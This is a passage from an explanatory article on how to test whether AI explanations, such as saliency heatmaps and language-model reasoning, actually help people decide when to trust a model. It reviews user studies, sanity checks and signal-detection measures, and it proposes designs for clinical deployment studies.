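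Expertise seems to help people resist wrong outputs, though the evidence is mixed. Among the radiographers, students were more likely than qualified staff to say that the heatmap had changed their mind (23.5% against 14.3%). When the AI was wrong, its combined feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3, but differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues found no relation between dermatologists' years of experience and how much explanations helped them, although their earlier study found that those more involved in dermoscopy (examining skin with a magnifying instrument) benefited more. Practice with the particular kind of image may matter more than years in the profession.

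People may also give too little attention to the outputs where an explanation could help most. Dermatologists looked longest at the cases where they disagreed with the AI. With explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points per case when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed, and the pattern was similar without explanations. But errors are most likely to get through when the AI is wrong and the doctor agrees, and an explanation can prevent these errors only if the doctor examines it despite having no doubts.

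## What evidence would show that explanations support trust decisions?

A person can trust a good model for a bad reason, and would then keep trusting it even if it got worse. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines warranted trust in a way that excludes such cases. In this account, a person trusts a model when they believe it will keep to a "contract" and accept the risk that it won't. The contract can be any stated behaviour, such as catching 95% of the pneumonia cases at a particular hospital. Trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes the trust, so that changing this ability would change the trust.

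Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may often be right. But if someone secretly damaged the model, the interface would look the same and the user would still trust it.

The definition leads to a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change the model's real quality (by damaging the model, improving it or replacing it with a system that is always right), and measure trust again. Jacovi and colleagues take the size of the change in trust as the level of warranted trust.

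To credit an explanation with that change, researchers also need a control group, because people may notice a damaged model just from its wrong answers. If $T$ is the level of trust, or the share of people who approve the model, the explanation's contribution is

$$C=\big(T^{\text{expl}}_{\text{sound}}-T^{\text{expl}}_{\text{faulty}}\big)-\big(T^{\text{control}}_{\text{sound}}-T^{\text{control}}_{\text{faulty}}\big)$$

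An explanation that raises trust in sound and faulty models by the same amount contributes nothing.

### Why higher trust is not evidence

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether written explanations make charts and heatmaps easier to understand. In a preregistered experiment, 128 people saw seven scenarios twice, once with only the chart or heatmap and once with added text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial language model. Half saw the versions with text first. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood the model and that they trusted its prediction.

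The texts raised average understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01, both statistically significant increases. An earlier experiment with 63 other people and an older language model had similar results.

None of this shows that the extra trust was warranted. The experiment didn't vary the quality of the models or test whether participants could spot a wrong prediction. It also measured participants' understanding only by asking them whether they understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

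Only one of the seven scenarios involved an image, a heatmap of a suspected defect on a circuit board. It had the largest gain in reported understanding (0.53 points). But participants also read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study, and some of the added trust may have come from that endorsement. The earlier result is more relevant than the ratings because it measured inspectors' decisions.

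In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that deserved no trust. It predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The experiment used tables of personal and academic data, not images.

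The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to three groups. Each person saw the model's predictions while judging whether eight candidates would pass. The baseline group also saw each candidate's profile and a note on who had built the model. The second group saw the same information plus accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was correct, but nothing on it showed that the model used only race and gender.

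| Measure | Most information | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (score) | 34.2 | 26.4 |

Trust scores averaged 25.3 in the group with the most information and 16.8 in the baseline group. The model was the same for everyone, so its quality can't account for the difference, and no participant worked out the rule. People with more information also rated the model as fairer on race, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

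The experiment by Correll and colleagues shows that a display can be accurate and popular while making people worse at rejecting errors, so neither accurate content nor user satisfaction is enough to show that an explanation supports trust decisions. The experiment doesn't show that honest explanations mislead people, because the researchers deliberately left out statistics that would have exposed the model, such as the importance of each feature.

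### An order for the tests

Better evidence can build up in five steps, from inexpensive laboratory checks to trials in service:

1. The explanation changes when the model changes.
2. It differs between sound and faulty models.
3. People who use it tell sound from faulty models, or right from wrong outputs, better than people in control groups do.
4. Their decisions improve when the model is wrong as well as when it is right.
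5. Outcomes improve in service.

It makes sense to run them in this order. If an explanation doesn't depend on the model, any benefit in a trial with radiologists must have another cause, such as a longer look at the image.

### Does the explanation depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. The model-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compares the maps before and after. The data-randomisation test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so if its maps match those of a properly trained network, they can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

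Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its pixel scores soon became unrelated to the original ones, but a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Someone judging by eye could mistake the map of a randomised network for that of a trained one.

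Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, disputed what a failure means. They pointed out that some of the test images contain a single object, such as a handwritten digit on a blank background. Highlighting the digit is reasonable for both a trained and an untrained network, so similar maps are weak evidence about the method. They built tasks in which the right maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but it suggests that the choice of task caused some of the 2018 failures.

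Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the usual measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$. It includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. For two maps of pure noise, the covariance is about zero, so the measure rates them as very different. That counts as a pass, and a noisy method can therefore outscore an informative one.

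They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, so the grass should be blank in the maps from both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and recorded how the output changed. On this test, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

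These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but its critics agree that an explanation must depend on the model. Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both versions to object detectors, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a faithfulness measure, a stability measure and at least one randomisation check in its reporting checklist.

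The choice of faithfulness measure can also decide the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that common measures rank the same pair of explanations differently. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures how far the output falls when the highlighted parts are removed, while sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those parts remain. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. A map that marked only one of them would score very well on sufficiency, since that region alone preserves the answer, but very poorly on comprehensiveness, since removing it changes almost nothing. Researchers should therefore choose a measure that fits the decision, and do so before they see the results.

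People can also manipulate explanations, so an independent evaluator should compute them instead of accepting the vendor's.

### Does it differ between sound and faulty models?

Randomising every weight changes a network drastically, so a method can pass that test and still produce the same map for a classifier that relies on chest drains and one that doesn't. A more direct test compares networks that differ only in whether they have the fault, as the planted-signal experiments did with hospital tags.

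A single pair of networks proves little, because starting weights also affect the maps. With five sound and five faulty networks, an uninformative score would have only a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every faulty network above every sound one. As in the driving audit, researchers should also compute the same kind of score from the networks' ordinary outputs.

### Do people judge better or just accept more?

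Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people accept more of its outputs:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 85% | 92% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 55% |
| Correct decisions | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| d-prime | 1.29 | 1.28 |

A decision is correct if the person accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one. The share of correct decisions is $0.8\times0.85+0.2\times0.60=0.800$ without explanations and $0.8\times0.92+0.2\times0.45=0.826$ with them. A study that measured only this share would report an improvement of 2.6 percentage points.

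The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general tendency to say yes. Its measure of ability, d-prime, is

$$d'=z\big(P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})\big)-z\big(P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without explanations, $d'=1.04-(-0.25)=1.29$. With them, $d'=1.41-0.13=1.28$. People are no better at recognising errors when they see explanations. They accept more outputs, both right and wrong, which raises their overall accuracy because most outputs are right.

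Telling people how accurate the model is could probably produce the same result. With a d-prime of 1.28, someone who chose the best level of acceptance for this model would be correct about 83% of the time.

Whether greater acceptance is desirable depends on how much harm each type of error does. For every 1,000 outputs, these explanations prevent 56 wrongful rejections and cause 30 more wrongful acceptances. If a wrongful acceptance does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the explanations do more harm than good. If the model's accuracy fell to 60%, the same changes in acceptance rates would lower the share of correct decisions by 1.8 points.

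D-prime assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Researchers can avoid this assumption by asking people to rate each output from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right" and computing the AUROC of the ratings.

A study of language models shows how much this analysis can matter. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave participants difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers, with a bonus for every correct judgement. The d-prime values below follow from the published acceptance rates:

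| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's judgement and that the model's reasoning merely persuaded them, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, while the summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The standard error of a difference between two of these d-prime values is about 0.26, so even the largest gap could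 be due to chance.

The two-sided arguments still look promising for catching errors, because they had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers.

### What to compare explanations with

An improvement in judgement could come from something that accompanies an explanation. Four controls deal with the likeliest alternatives:

| Control | What participants get | Alternative that it tests |
|---|---|---|
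| Prediction only | The model's output | The output alone produced the benefit |
| Confidence score | The output and an estimate of how likely it is to be right | A single number would do as well |
| Placebo explanation | The output and an explanation that looks real but carries no information about it | Any authoritative-looking display would do as well |
| Equal time | The same time with the image in every group | A longer look produced the benefit |

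A good placebo explanation has to be believable. In place of a real heatmap, researchers could use the heatmap from a different X-ray with the same diagnosis. Random blobs are easier to dismiss, although participants in the age-guessing experiment rated them almost as highly as real heatmaps.

The confidence score should be calibrated, so that outputs with a score of 70% are right about 70% of the time. An explanation that beats only a badly calibrated score may just be making up for a fault that is easy to fix.

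### A study of a deployment decision

A study of trust decisions should recruit people who approve models, such as hospital physicists and machine learning engineers. Each participant reviews one chest X-ray classifier and decides whether the hospital should use it. Half of the classifiers contain a planted shortcut. The researchers choose classifiers with and without the shortcut that score similarly on the ordinary test. Those with the shortcut count as unfit because their AUROC falls below a set limit on hidden images where the shortcut misleads them.

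Every participant gets an hour, the same test results and the same tools for running further tests. The control group gets only these. A second group also gets explanations of the classifier under review, and a placebo group also gets explanations computed on a different, sound classifier. The main outcome is the contribution $C$ defined above, with approval rates as the measure of trust.

Suppose the control group approves 80% of the sound classifiers and 70% of the faulty ones, and explanations reduce approval of faulty ones to 40% without affecting the sound ones. Then $C=(0.80-0.40)-(0.80-0.70)=0.30$. For an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviewers for each combination of group and classifier type is

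$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sum p(1-p)}{C^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.77}{0.30^2}\approx 68$$

where the sum covers the four approval rates. Three groups and two types of classifier make 408 reviewers. An effect half as large would require about four times as many.

Each reviewer in a group should see a different classifier, since a result from one planted tag would apply only to that tag. The study therefore needs 68 sound and 68 faulty networks, with faults ranging from obvious markers to faint blurs. This is feasible, since Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 networks for each of their planted signals. Finding 408 qualified reviewers would be harder. Fewer would be needed if each person reviewed several classifiers, but people who had found one planted fault would start looking for others.

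Explanations that only make reviewers more suspicious would also not count as a success under this outcome, because approval would fall for sound and faulty classifiers alike and $C$ would stay near zero.

### A study of single outputs

To study decisions about single outputs, researchers could have radiologists each judge 100 X-rays with a classifier that is right on 80 of them. They would draw each radiologist's images at random from a large collection, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual cases. One group would see only the predictions, and a second would also see calibrated confidence scores. A third would see predictions, scores and real explanations, and a fourth would see the same with placebo explanations instead of real ones. All four groups would get the same time per image.

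The main outcome is each radiologist's d-prime, and the main comparison is between confidence scores alone and confidence scores with real explanations. Suppose that with scores alone, radiologists accept 85% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. A useful explanation might reduce acceptance of wrong outputs to 30%, which would raise d-prime from 1.29 to 1.56.

The sample size depends on how much d-prime varies between radiologists. With 80 right and 20 wrong outputs, chance alone gives each person's estimate a standard deviation of about 0.33. If true ability varies with a standard deviation of 0.30, the two combine to about 0.45, and each group needs

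$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.45^2}{0.27^2}\approx 44$$

radiologists, or 176 in total. The figure of 0.30 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. If it were 0.50, each group would need 78. Either number is far above the median of 10 participants in the clinical studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed.

Before the study begins, the researchers should require that d-prime rises, that radiologists accept wrong outputs at a lower rate, and that the rate at which they accept correct ones doesn't drop by more than a small margin, such as three percentage points. Without the requirement on wrong outputs, explanations could pass by making radiologists accept more correct outputs while missing just as many errors.

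### Outcomes in service

Radiologists in an experiment know that someone is watching, and no patient suffers if they are wrong. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only when the person has something to lose, so the experiment may not measure trust. A trial in routine clinical practice could switch explanations on in randomly chosen weeks or hospitals and record missed diagnoses, unnecessary treatments and reading time.

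Such a trial has to be large because serious errors are rare. Detecting a fall in missed pneumonia from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 ill patients in each group. If one patient in ten is ill, that means about 67,000 X-rays per group, and more if patients at the same hospital resemble one another. Only a large hospital network could do this, which is a good reason to run the smaller studies first.

Deployment decisions are even harder to follow up because each hospital approves few models. Hospitals would have to pool their records of which models they approved, what evidence they had, and which models they later restricted or withdrew.

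### Is performance testing enough?

A patient can reasonably trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses without knowing how the doctor reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a model's observed behaviour extrinsic, and they accept that it can be warranted. On this view, a hospital should test a classifier thoroughly on its own patients, keep testing it in service, and do without explanations. Researchers also need performance tests to find out whether explanations work, so a hospital that has those tests could base its decision on them directly.

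Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation behind it. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the test data must have correct labels and represent the cases the model will meet, any shift over time must be negligible, and the metric must measure what the contract specifies. Vision systems often violate these conditions. For example, the pneumonia classifier relied on a hospital shortcut, and labels in production can be late or missing.

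Explanations can reveal gaps in the tests by showing what a model relies on. For example, an engineer who sees a chest drain highlighted knows to collect X-rays of untreated patients. This is a good reason to use explanations to suggest tests, but engineers still need the results of the new test to judge whether the classifier is fit for use. Slice discovery and image-editing agents can also suggest tests, so explanations need to find faults that those methods miss when given the same amount of time. The deployment study above could measure this if its shared tools included those methods.

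A radiologist can't use an overall test accuracy of 80% to decide which predictions to doubt, because the figure is the same for every X-ray. A calibrated confidence score partly helps without an explanation, but it can be high for a wrong prediction on a group of X-rays that the calibration data didn't cover. A radiologist who could see that the classifier had relied on a drain might catch such an error.

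Trust based on a model's reasoning, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic, requires a person to understand correctly how the model reached its output and to already have a view of what good reasoning would be. A radiologist may know what good reasoning about pneumonia looks like, but can't tell from a heatmap alone whether it accurately shows how the model reached its output. If a hospital can label a few thousand recent X-rays of its own patients, including enough from each important slice, testing the model on them is probably a better basis for deployment than explanations. A hospital without those labels needs explanations more, but is also less able to check them.
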